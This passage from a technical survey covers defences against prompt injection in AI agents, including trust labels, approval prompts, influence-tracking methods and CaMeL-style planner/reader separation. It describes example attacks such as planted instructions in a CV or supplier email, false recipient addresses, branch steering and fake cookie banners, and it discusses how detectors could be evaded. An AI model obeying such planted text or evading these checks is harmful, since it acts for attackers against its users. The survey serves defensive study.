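The assumption of independence matters a great deal here, because untrusted reads tend to cluster. Some tasks involve the open web and others only the user's own files. If one session in twenty read nothing but untrusted text and the rest read none, the average rate of untrusted reads would still be 5%, but 95% of sessions would stay trusted however long they ran. By contrast, an agent that sorts a public inbox will probably lose its trusted label at the first read.

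The word "creep" better suits confidentiality labels that list permitted readers, because each new document can remove a few more people from the list until the agent cannot send its work to anyone. It is slightly misleading for a label with only two values, which changes in a single jump.

### Changing the order or starting again

An agent can postpone the jump by doing its trusted work first, such as setting the workshop reminder before searching for hotels. This doesn't weaken security, because the soundness argument holds for any order of work.

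Reordering cannot help when an action, such as emailing the hotel results, needs the untrusted text. Costa and colleagues found that many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file lowers the integrity of the context, which blocks most of the banking tools even with Fides, their more sophisticated planner.

The model also has to avoid unnecessary reading. In one Slack task, GPT-4o requested a list of channels even though the user had already named the channel, and reading the list made the context lose its trusted label.

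Another remedy is to discard the context, but then the agent forgets what it has read. After the hotel search, the agent could set the reminder in a new session from the user's own words, but it could not put the hotel results in an email without bringing them and their untrusted label back into the context.

The new session's opening request also has to come from the user, or from a program whose choices the attacker could not have influenced. If a hijacked agent could write a trusted request for its successor, it could pass on the injected instruction.

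Starting a fresh context window also does not change anything outside the model, including saved files and permissions to use other services. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that temporary authority expire when a task ends. It also warns that stopping a task may not cancel an access token that another service already holds, so companies need to be able to revoke access separately.

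### Asking the user

A program can also ask the user to approve an action that the label would block. Meta's rule requires such approval, or another reliable check, when a session needs all three properties. OpenAI recommends that an agent pause for a policy decision or an approval when a legitimate task goes beyond its original scope.

The objection is that frequent prompts train people to approve without reading. Meta acknowledges that a design that satisfies its rule could still fail, for example if a user blindly confirms a warning.

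Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this problem, from its coding agent Claude Code. The agent used to ask for approval by default before every file write and shell command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

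A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. At some point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts. But the setting was the same throughout, so it does not easily explain why the testers did worse in longer sessions. Part of the decline could be a selection effect, if the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who had been clicking quickly from the start.

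This pattern is a problem for a context label that triggers approval prompts instead of blocking actions. In the illustration above, with 50 reads and *p* = 0.05, about 32 of the 50 actions would need approval. The prompts would come mostly late in the session, when the testers were least likely to catch a dangerous command. Approving one action wouldn't make the context trusted again, so the next action would trigger another prompt.

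Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that approved some shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

People may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users presumably rejected some plans because they were poor, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would spot an attack. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers a consequential action's proposed effect, the resource it affects and its destination, rather than only the name of a familiar service.

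Anthropic's own answer is auto mode, which it made the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. A classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as risky. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions.

The company also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. That result is weak evidence about the classifier, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model.

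Willison considers auto mode better than constant prompts, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He wants more independent confirmation that auto mode stops prompt injection. For example, it might miss a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing the code.

A classifier lets long sessions continue, but it doesn't offer the guarantee of a context label, because safety again depends on a model detecting the attack. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

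## Can a trust label be followed through a language model?

A context label often marks too much as untrusted. In the workshop session, the hotel pages may have had no effect on the reminder the agent set afterwards in the user's own words. If a program could establish this, it could leave the reminder trusted and let the agent continue.

A language model computes each output token from all the tokens before it, so any input token can influence any output token. The influence may be tiny, but nothing in the model's design guarantees that it is zero. The only clearly sound rule is therefore to give the output the join of all the input labels. A finer rule drops some of those labels, and each one dropped requires an argument that the input carrying it did not matter.

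*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes following trust labels through a language model as an open problem. It suggests measuring how much information an output carries about each input, and removing or altering inputs to observe how the model's choice of actions changes. Newer systems still use the join of the input labels. *Flowsh* (2026), a shell in which agents run commands, gives each output the labels of all the inputs that may have influenced it.

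A program can withhold an input and have the model produce the output again, which guarantees that the new output does not depend on that input. It can also keep the original output and test how much the input affected it, but this only estimates whether the output is independent of the input.

Proof is a demanding standard because models generate text partly at random. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for agent programs, guarantees a probabilistic form of noninterference. Roughly, and leaving aside programs that never finish, changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probability of any trusted output. An estimate would match this guarantee only if it were right about every text an attacker might have written, not just the one the model read.

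### Permissive propagation

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, keep only the labels of the documents that a model needed for its answer. With two labels, trusted and untrusted, the method works like this:

1. The model answers the user's question from all the documents.
2. The program computes how likely the model would be to give the same answer from the trusted documents alone.
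3. If the answer is almost as likely, the program discards it and has the model write a new one from the trusted documents.
4. The program returns the new answer with a trusted label. If the answer was much less likely at step 2, the label stays untrusted.

"Almost as likely" means that

*U*(answer, all documents) − *U*(answer, trusted documents) ≤ λ

where *U* is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds a text, and λ is a tolerance that the designer sets. With more than two labels, the program tries progressively more permissive ones and keeps the documents that each allows.

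The guarantee comes entirely from writing the answer again without the untrusted documents. A prompt injection in those documents might make the check at step 2 give the wrong result, but it cannot affect the new answer, provided the documents are labelled correctly. If a program will need a trusted answer, it can skip the check and give the model only the trusted documents from the start. The check predicts whether leaving out the other documents will make the answer worse.

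Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two sizes of Llama 2, an older open-weight model. One test had 64 questions about invented people's birth dates and identity numbers. Each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, which gave about 16,000 possible combinations. The program found exactly the right minimal combinations for 86% of the questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for 13% at best.

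Ordinary prose was harder. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 3,465 questions about pairs of news articles, one trusted and one untrusted. A more permissive label was possible for 647 of the questions, and the smaller model found the more permissive label for 57% of these and the larger model for 39%. Some of the labels that the program relaxed were too permissive, because the original answer had depended on the untrusted article. This was true of 23% of the relaxed labels with the smaller model and 19% with the larger. Writing the answer again stops such a mistake from becoming a security failure, but the new answer may be worse.

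The third test used 40 hand-written agent conversations. In half of them, the agent didn't need the untrusted search result. The program relaxed the label in 17 of those 20 cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. The new answers matched the reference answers about as well as the original answers had. When the agent needed the untrusted result, removing it lowered the similarity to the reference by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

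The first two tests make the method look somewhat better than it is, because at step 2 the researchers mostly used the dataset's correct answer instead of one the model had written. They tried both kinds of answer on the agent conversations, and with the correct answers the program relaxed the label in all 20 cases.

An attacker who knows the method cannot get planted text into a trusted answer, but can try to keep the label from improving. Siddiqui and colleagues note that distracting material could do this, leaving the agent as restricted as before. The decision to relax a label also depends on the untrusted documents, which the program uses at step 2, so an attacker can influence whether a trusted answer appears, though not what it contains. With confidentiality labels, the same decision could reveal a little about a secret document to anyone who sees whether the answer became public.

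The method also lets trusted sources endorse information. If a university's IT department confirms a command that first appeared on an untrusted website, the model can write its answer from the department's message alone.

### RTBAS

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, apply the same principle to every step of an agent's run. They object that permissive propagation labels a single response without specifying how labels should spread through later tool calls. They also estimate that it would need 16 to 64 extra model calls with a typical set of four to six security levels. RTBAS works as follows:

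1. A screener examines the conversation history and selects the parts that seem relevant to the agent's next step.
2. The system joins the labels of those parts.
3. It redacts every part of the history whose own label is not covered by the joined label.
4. The model chooses its next tool call from what remains.
5. If the policy does not allow a call with the joined label, the system asks the user to confirm it.
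6. The tool's result takes the joined label as well as any label of its own.

If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, the screener in effect chooses whether to show the model everything or only the trusted text. The model's call is labeled trusted only if the model saw nothing but trusted text. A bad choice can hide text that the task needs or trigger a needless confirmation request, but it cannot put a trusted label on a call from a model that has read the attacker's text.

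Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One prompts a second language model to identify which parts of the history matter. The other runs a small open-weight model over the text and computes attention scores, which estimate how much harder the output would be to predict if a given input token were missing. A small neural network then classifies each part as relevant or irrelevant, with 81% accuracy on test data.

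The researchers ran RTBAS on AgentDojo's 629 security cases with GPT-4o and skipped every call that would have needed confirmation. RTBAS stopped all the attacks that violated its policy. It did not track one possible injection in the office workspace because the text was labeled as trusted, as the user's own writing.

Without attacks, the agent's utility fell by 10% with the model-based screener and 7.4% with the attention-based one. Slack tasks were affected most, with only 22% and 33% completed, respectively, because they often require the agent to act on what it reads on untrusted websites. The agent could presumably have completed more of them if the user had been allowed to confirm calls.

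A separate set of 37 tasks tested privacy in shopping, payments and flight booking. The model-based screener led to unnecessary confirmation requests in 8% of tasks, compared with 30% for a system that asked before every call. In 11% of tasks it hid private data that the agent needed, compared with 51% for a system that hid all private data.

An attacker who understood the screener could try to make planted text look relevant to as many steps as possible. The user would then get many confirmation requests, and Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code suggests that people catch fewer dangerous commands as they see more prompts. RTBAS provides no guarantees about a call once the user has approved it.

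### Geometric Information Flow

Regenerating an output takes extra computation and may lose useful information. Geometric Information Flow (*GIF*; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the original output and measures how strongly each part of the input influenced it.

A language model first turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF measures how strongly a passage, such as a sentence from a web page, influences the next output token. The influence is strong if adding a little random noise to the passage's embeddings would noticeably change the probabilities of that token. The formal measure is the mutual information *I*(*U*; *Y*), which is how much the next token *Y* reveals about the noise *U*. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

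Calculating this directly would take too long for a large model. GIF approximates the model's behaviour near the actual input and computes

GIF = ½ log det(*I* + τ*M*)

Here *I* is the identity matrix and τ is the variance of the noise. The matrix *M* describes how far a small change to the passage, in each possible direction, moves the probabilities of the next token. Štorek and colleagues prove that

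*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ GIF + *o*(τ)

as τ approaches zero, where *o*(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. They checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. Their working system uses a faster, randomised estimate of the influence, for which a similar bound holds with high probability.

The theorem covers only small changes to the embeddings, but an attacker can write an entirely different sentence. Štorek and colleagues state that they do not analyse arbitrary changes to the prompt. A low GIF score therefore does not prove that the model would have produced the same output without the passage. GIF has a proved bound on a narrower quantity, but it only estimates whether an input mattered.

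The formula also suggests that the score could mislead when a model is almost certain of its next token, because small changes then barely move the probabilities, whatever made the model so certain. If the model is choosing between two tokens, the same small shift in its raw scores for them changes the probabilities about 250 times less when one token has a probability of 0.999 than when both are equally likely. An instruction that the model follows with near certainty could therefore get a low score. The working system reduces this problem by ranking the parts of the input against one another instead of using their scores directly.

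In one of the paper's examples, an agent checks a CV against an employer's hiring criteria. The CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, which the agent follows. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the planted instruction, 27 to the system message containing the criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

The researchers tested GIF with six open-weight models on two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and MSB, and on AgentDAM, which tests for privacy leaks in web tasks. For each run, they took the 50 input tokens that most influenced an action and calculated what share belonged to the planted or private text. The table shows how often this share was higher in a run that broke the policy than in one that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

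| Benchmark | Violation | GIF | RTBAS's attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | Prompt injection | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | Privacy leak | 0.75 | 0.57 |

This test relied on the benchmarks to identify the planted and private text, and a deployed system would not have that information. In a more realistic test, GIF highlighted the one to three most influential passages with a relevant label, and a language model decided whether to allow the action. On every accuracy measure, this method's score was 0.97 to 1.22 times the score from giving the same model the full transcript. With one passage highlighted, it used 63% to 73% fewer tokens on AgentDojo and MSB.

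GIF's higher scores in the table do not make it more secure than RTBAS. RTBAS can tolerate a poor detector because it withholds the untrusted text before the model makes a trusted call. In GIF's realistic test, a model made the final decision after reading the highlighted passages, including any the attacker had written. A designer could combine the two methods by using GIF to choose what to withhold and then regenerating the output.

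An attacker who knew about GIF could look for text that changes the output while its measured influence stays low. Keeping the target model private would offer limited protection, because an attacker might be able to estimate the influence scores with a much smaller model. Štorek and colleagues found that using a model with 0.6 billion parameters in place of one 200 times larger, which takes less compute, changed F1, a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms, by at most 0.7 points. The attacks in the three benchmarks were not designed to evade GIF, so the results provide little evidence about this risk.

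### NeuroTaint and TaintBench

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader idea of taint. Its system, NeuroTaint, looks for untrusted content that was reworded but kept its meaning, and for content that changed an agent's decision without appearing in the result. It also saves labels alongside the agent's stored notes, so it can connect a document from one session to a report the agent writes days later. NeuroTaint audits logs after the agent has acted, so it can help explain an attack but does not block one.

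For each consequential action in a log, NeuroTaint finds the untrusted sources that could have reached it and makes up to five checks:

1. It searches the action for a unique marker that it added to the source when the agent read it.
2. It looks for sequences of text that the source and the action share.
3. It compares their meanings, using embeddings of the two texts.
4. It repeats that comparison with short chunks of the source, in case a long document contains only one relevant paragraph.
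5. If nothing matches, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained neutral text.

For the last check, which is counterfactual, NeuroTaint relies on the judge model's prediction instead of replaying the run with the neutral text. The judge also supplies its own confidence figure. All five checks provide evidence of influence, but none can rule it out.

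To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, untrusted content influences the action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. A baseline modelled on Fides, the labelling system of Costa and colleagues, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

That comparison is a weak argument against ordinary labels. The baseline flagged nothing in four frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. It also lost track of sources when a session ended. If every source were labeled correctly, a conservative context-window label would miss no influence within a session, but it would raise many false alarms.

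NeuroTaint's own precision is also in some doubt. Cai and colleagues set the threshold for similar meaning at 0.60 for ordinary comparisons but 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If those policies apply to TaintBench's harmless scenarios, the detector was less sensitive in the scenarios where any alarm would be false. Even so, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the agent's output shared a topic with an untrusted source but did not come from it.

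Ten of the 13 cases NeuroTaint missed involved repeated rewording or delayed reuse, which made the source harder to recognise. An attacker could try to obscure the source or mislead the judge model, which reads the original history. The counterfactual check may also fail when two sources push the agent towards the same action, because NeuroTaint neutralises one source at a time and the other might still cause the action. Permissive propagation avoids this problem by withholding all the untrusted documents together.

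### A summary that leaves something out

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a company's own test reports for a manager. One report records that a pump failed a pressure test. The agent has also read an email from the pump's supplier that contains a planted instruction not to mention the failure. The agent obeys, yet every sentence in its summary is true and comes from the reports.

If the program withholds the email and has the model write the summary again, the planted sentence cannot affect the new version. The model might still leave out the failed test by mistake, but the attacker would not be the cause.

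The original summary is much harder to assess. It is a plausible summary of the reports, so permissive propagation might well rate it almost as likely without the email. If the program then labeled the original trusted, the attack would succeed. The method is safe because it returns the new summary instead.

If the RTBAS screener classifies the email as irrelevant, the system redacts it and the attack fails. If the screener classifies the email as relevant, the summary is untrusted and the user may have to approve sending it. But the user couldn't tell from the summary that a failed test was missing.

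Methods that look for traces of the input in a model's output can miss instructions that influence the output without appearing in it. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies how each piece of a prompt appears in the output, from exact copying to complete absence. This helps when analysing software that calls language models. The method reached an F1 of 81.7% in tracking taint, compared with 47.5% for assuming that every input reaches the output. But the paper's example of complete absence is a system message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, and such a message can shape the whole answer. A request to leave something out can also shape an answer without appearing in it.

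NeuroTaint's first four checks would have the same difficulty. Its counterfactual question could catch the omission, but only if the judge model predicted that the agent would otherwise have mentioned the pump. GIF might detect the planted sentence's influence where the summary changed subject, especially if the model had come close to mentioning the failure. An alarm from either system would be useful, but the lack of one would not show that the summary was complete.

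Withholding the email works here because the user asked only about the company's reports. If the user had also asked for the supplier's explanation, the model would have needed to read the email, and the model's summary would have had to remain untrusted.

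## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

An agent can read untrusted text without letting it control the agent's actions if one model reads the text and another calls the tools. The model that calls the tools never receives the untrusted text, so there is no need to work out how a trust label passes through a model.

### The dual-LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a design with two language models. The privileged model takes requests from the user, plans and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

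Suppose that the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The planner asks the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name $VAR1.
2. The controller does this without showing the planner the email.
3. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1 from the quarantined model.
4. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2.
5. The planner tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

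If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it but can only produce text. The planner receives two variable names and none of the attacker's text.

The trust boundary is between two context windows. The planner's context contains only trusted text, so a context-window label on it would stay trusted for the whole session. The quarantined model's context becomes untrusted immediately, but this matters little because that model makes no tool calls. The variable names work like the sealed values in the coarse-grained programming language described earlier, since the planner can pass them on without reading their contents.

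Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model chooses from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them and then show it to the planner. An attacker may be able to change which category the model chooses but cannot attach an instruction to it.

Willison described his own proposal as "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner would undo the protection. The quarantined model's answer could also trick the user, for example with instructions to paste encoded private data into a website.

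### How CaMeL runs a task

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a further weakness, using an example from the Google DeepMind researchers who found it. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different address. The planner then sends the document to the attacker without having read any malicious text.

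The researchers' own system, CaMeL (2025), keeps the two models and adds labels to individual values. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted version of Python. It does this before the agent reads any outside data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
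3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model as a function and specifies the type of answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its *Sources*, which record where it came from, and its *Readers*, who are the people allowed to see it. It also tracks which values the program derived from which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short Python function that looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

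For Bob's document, a simplified program might look like this:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting-notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address?", notes, EmailAddress)
title   = ask_quarantined("Document Bob wants?", notes, Text)
file    = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

The table shows what an attacker could achieve by planting text in the notes if the policy requires a trusted recipient who is allowed to read the attachment. In the last row, the program takes Bob's address from the user's contacts.

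| Planted text | Separate models only | With value labels |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to forward the whole inbox | Fails, because the program has no such call | Fails |
| A false address for Bob | The attacker receives the document | The policy denies the call |
| The title of a different document | Bob receives the wrong document | The policy denies the call only if Bob may not read that document |

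Separating the models stops the first attack, and only the value labels stop the second. Neither fully stops the third, because a label shows that the title came from the notes but not whether it is the right one.

The policy also can't distinguish a false address from Bob's real one when both come from the notes. Willison explains that the system can send the email without asking if the user already trusts the address, and can otherwise ask for approval. He was enthusiastic about CaMeL but worried about how much work it leaves to users, who have to maintain policies and answer prompts.

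### Control-flow integrity

The protection in the first row of the table is called control-flow integrity. In conventional software security, it means that a program can follow only the paths its security policy permits. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapt the term to agents in two steps:

- A control-flow plan is a program, written in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, given the values that earlier steps return.
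- An agent has control-flow integrity if it can only follow a control-flow plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools.

CaMeL gives a single agent this property even without policies, but Peters-Gill and colleagues show that the property can fail when one CaMeL agent passes its results to another as instructions. The property also does not cover a call's arguments, so an attacker can replace Bob's address while the agent still makes the planned calls in the planned order.

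The definition also allows a plan to branch on untrusted data. The data can select a branch that the planner wrote, but cannot add a new one. The protection that control-flow integrity gives the user therefore depends on what the planner put in the plan.

| Way of planning | What untrusted data can decide |
|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of calls | The values that the calls use |
| Program with prepared branches | Also which branch runs, and how often a loop repeats |
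| Replanning after reading the text | Also which calls the planner makes next, within whatever limits the policy sets |

Fides, a system by Costa and colleagues, replans one call at a time but normally shows the planner only the names of untrusted values. A planner can therefore replan without reading the untrusted text.

For example, suppose the user asks the agent to cancel a hotel booking if the notes show that the meeting has moved online. The program needs only a yes or no from the quarantined model, so an attacker can't make it cancel a flight, though a false statement in the notes can still make it cancel the hotel. With ten yes-or-no questions like this, a program could run in up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different ways, all built from calls the planner wrote.

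Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). The attacker can carry it out by giving the agent a false fact, without giving it an instruction. A designer who relies on prepared branches has to ask whether the user could accept the worst branch running at the wrong time.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks a call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do a lot of work before a policy stops it. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks the whole program before any tool runs:

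1. It turns the program into a finite-state machine, which is a map of the points the program can reach and the steps between them.
2. It marks values from the quarantined model and other untrusted sources as tainted, along with everything the program computes from them.
3. A model checker, which is software that examines every path through the map, tests the program against a set of rules.
4. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planner and asks for a corrected program.

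One rule suited to Bob's document would be

**AG**(*send_email* is called ⇒ the recipient is trusted)

where **AG** means "at every point on every path". The program above breaks this rule because the address comes from the quarantined model. The planner could correct it by looking up Bob in the user's contacts, and the agent would have lost only the time needed to write another program.

Rules can also cover the order of actions and whether the agent finishes what it starts. CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't naturally express such requirements. For an agent that handles security alerts, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one rule requiring approval before the agent isolates a computer from the network, and another requiring it to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opened.

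CaMeLoT ignores branch conditions and treats every branch as possible. This offers some protection against branch steering, because a program that satisfies a rule on every path will satisfy it whichever branch an attacker selects. But CaMeLoT may reject a safe program because of a path that could never run.

In tests on AgentDojo, CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies on tool calls. The other six depend at least partly on facts available only during the run, such as who can currently read a file, so CaMeL still has to check calls as they happen. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran both systems on the 97 user tasks without any attacks. On 22 tasks, the planner's program didn't do what the user had asked under either system. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, including 17 that both blocked.

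A further test used seven unsafe plans for handling a security alert, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the test shows that the extension works as intended but gives little evidence of how often such rules would matter.

### When the plan is in the data

A planner can write its program in advance only if the request shows which tools the task might need. Suppose the user says, "Do what John's email asks." The planner can write a line that fetches the email and another that has the quarantined model read it. It can't write the next line, because only the email shows which tool to call.

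The controller could show the planner the quarantined model's account of what John wants, but that account might include an attacker's instruction. Foerster and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of strictly separating planning from reading. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) excludes such requests from the scope of its system.

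Some of the difficulty comes from the request itself. *Trident* (2026) contrasts "Do what Jane's email says" with a request to finish the tasks in Jane's email about a weekend buffet. The buffet request limits the subject, so a policy could allow a message to the caterer and refuse to change the user's password. The first request sets no limits. If the email includes text that Jane forwarded from a stranger, no policy can always distinguish what the user wanted from what the stranger wanted, so any defence would sometimes have to ask the user.

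#### Preparing branches for John's email

Supporters of planning in advance can reply that most emails ask for one of a few things. The planner could have the quarantined model classify John's email as a request for a meeting, a file, a payment or something else, and write a branch for each:

- For a meeting, create an event and invite only John.
- For a file, send it to John's saved address if he is allowed to read it.
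- For a payment, ask the user.
- For anything else, show the user the email.

This would handle many ordinary emails, and an attacker who controlled the classification could do little harm. The meeting time and the choice of file would still come from the email, so the program would need value labels as well.

The reply is weaker for open-ended work. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent fixing failing software tests. Each error log determines what the agent should do next, and each fix changes the next log. They accept that branches can cover a few expected problems, such as a retired web address for a billing service, but argue that a planner often can't list every relevant problem in advance. They add that an attacker may be able to choose which branch the agent takes.

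A planner could avoid listing the possibilities by writing a loop that lets the quarantined model pick any tool and arguments, up to twenty times. This would cover nearly every email John might send. It would also satisfy the definition of control-flow integrity, since every call would follow a program written in advance, but the attacker could choose almost everything the agent did. *Kaer* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which plans that try to cover every case become either too complex to analyse or permissive enough to invite injection.

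More branches would not fix every failure either. *Trident* tests CaMeL on ReplanInject, a benchmark in which part of the plan depends on untrusted content in 43 of the 45 tasks. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the necessary information. So in many of the failed runs, the program contained a call the agent needed. The policies came from AgentDojo, and policies written for these tasks might have blocked fewer calls.

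#### How common such requests are

How much this matters seems to vary widely between benchmarks. Chow and colleagues cite an analysis of WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, which found that none of the tasks required an agent to take its plan from untrusted content. An ordinary program could complete 81% of the tasks by itself. The other 19% needed a model to interpret text, such as product reviews, but the program could still set the website operations in advance. The analysis assumed that a complete set of trusted website operations was available.

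Xiang and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to update its plan or policy, while *Trident* uses the broader definition from Fides and counts 20 as data-dependent. Xiang and colleagues think that benchmarks contain too few such tasks, which makes fixed plans look better than they are. Neither count measures how often real users ask for such tasks.

#### Replanning from limited answers

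A planner can also change its plan without reading the untrusted text. *Trident* describes a system in which the planner asks the quarantined model questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit of a budget, and a choice among *k* options uses log₂ *k* bits. The planner sees only a variable name in place of free text. A separate budget covers what the planner learns from whether calls succeed or fail.

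If the budgets are β and σ bits, an attacker can produce at most

2^(β+σ)

different runs, as long as the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' random choices stay the same. The definition of a run here covers the planner's calls and the replies it receives, but not the contents of hidden values.

In practice this is a loose limit. A typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone, and 19 bits can distinguish more than 500,000 possibilities. In the main tests, the budgets were too large to stop anything, so the protection came from hiding the text, checking each call against policies and asking the user. Even a single bit can do harm if it selects a harmful action that the policy allows.

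Attackers succeeded most often on requests like John's email, which say where to look and nothing else. ReplanInject has only three such tasks. When the researchers simulated a user who approved everything, attackers succeeded in 14% to 28% of runs on those tasks, depending on the model, compared with at most 5% across the whole benchmark. When they simulated a user who rejected every approval request showing the attacker's call, no attack on ReplanInject succeeded. Real users would probably fall between these extremes.

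Other designs replan only when something goes wrong. *Kaer* restricts the failure information sent to the planner to a list of conditions fixed before deployment. Chow and colleagues' web agent, Baya, gives its planner the existing program and a restricted error report, but no data from the website. Replanning this way can correct a badly formed request, but it can't reveal what John wants.

### Planning without seeing the screen

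CaMeL's planner needs to know in advance which operations are available. A tool such as *send_email* has a name and a description, but most websites don't offer a complete set of documented tools, so Chow and colleagues built a set by hand for each test site. The planner writes a program using those operations, and only the program interacts with the live site.

Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks. A conventional agent with access to website interfaces completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, no attacks succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% and 25.5% succeeded against the conventional agents. So separating planning from reading doesn't always reduce how many tasks an agent completes, at least when someone has prepared the site. But Baya took about 327 seconds per task, almost four times as long as the conventional agent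 with website interfaces.

#### Branches for everything the screen might show

Foerster and colleagues applied CaMeL to agents that look at screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard. Such agents normally look at the screen before every action, which is exactly what the planner must not do. The researchers' solution was to have the planner prepare branches for whatever the screen might show. Each part of the program follows three steps:

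1. **Observe:** a quarantined vision model describes the screen.
2. **Verify:** a quarantined model compares the description with something the planner predicted, such as a visible cookie banner.
3. **Act:** the interpreter uses the result to select a branch, which may click a button or try another approach.

These programs average 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. About half of a typical program consists of alternatives that don't run.

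The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications. Their figures imply that UI-TARS, a small open-weight model, completed 60 of the 339 automatically scored tasks without protection. With the new design, and helped by a stronger model as its planner, the agent completed 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks without protection. The protected version completed 31 of those 109 on the first attempt and 62 within five.

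These results support the reply that a planner can prepare for many situations it can't see. But the planner still misses a lot, since it took several independent attempts to reach the better figures. Repeating a task is harmless on a benchmark but may not be when an earlier attempt has already sent an email or paid a bill.

#### Steering a computer-use agent

All these branches give an attacker more ways to influence what the agent does. In one attack, Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. Programs for web tasks usually look for a cookie banner early on and click to dismiss it, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure, and asking a second vision model to confirm the first one's findings, but versions of their attacks got past both checks.

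Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies on values because a mouse click has no fixed meaning. The same click could open a menu or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen. Their system therefore shows what control-flow integrity achieves largely on its own.

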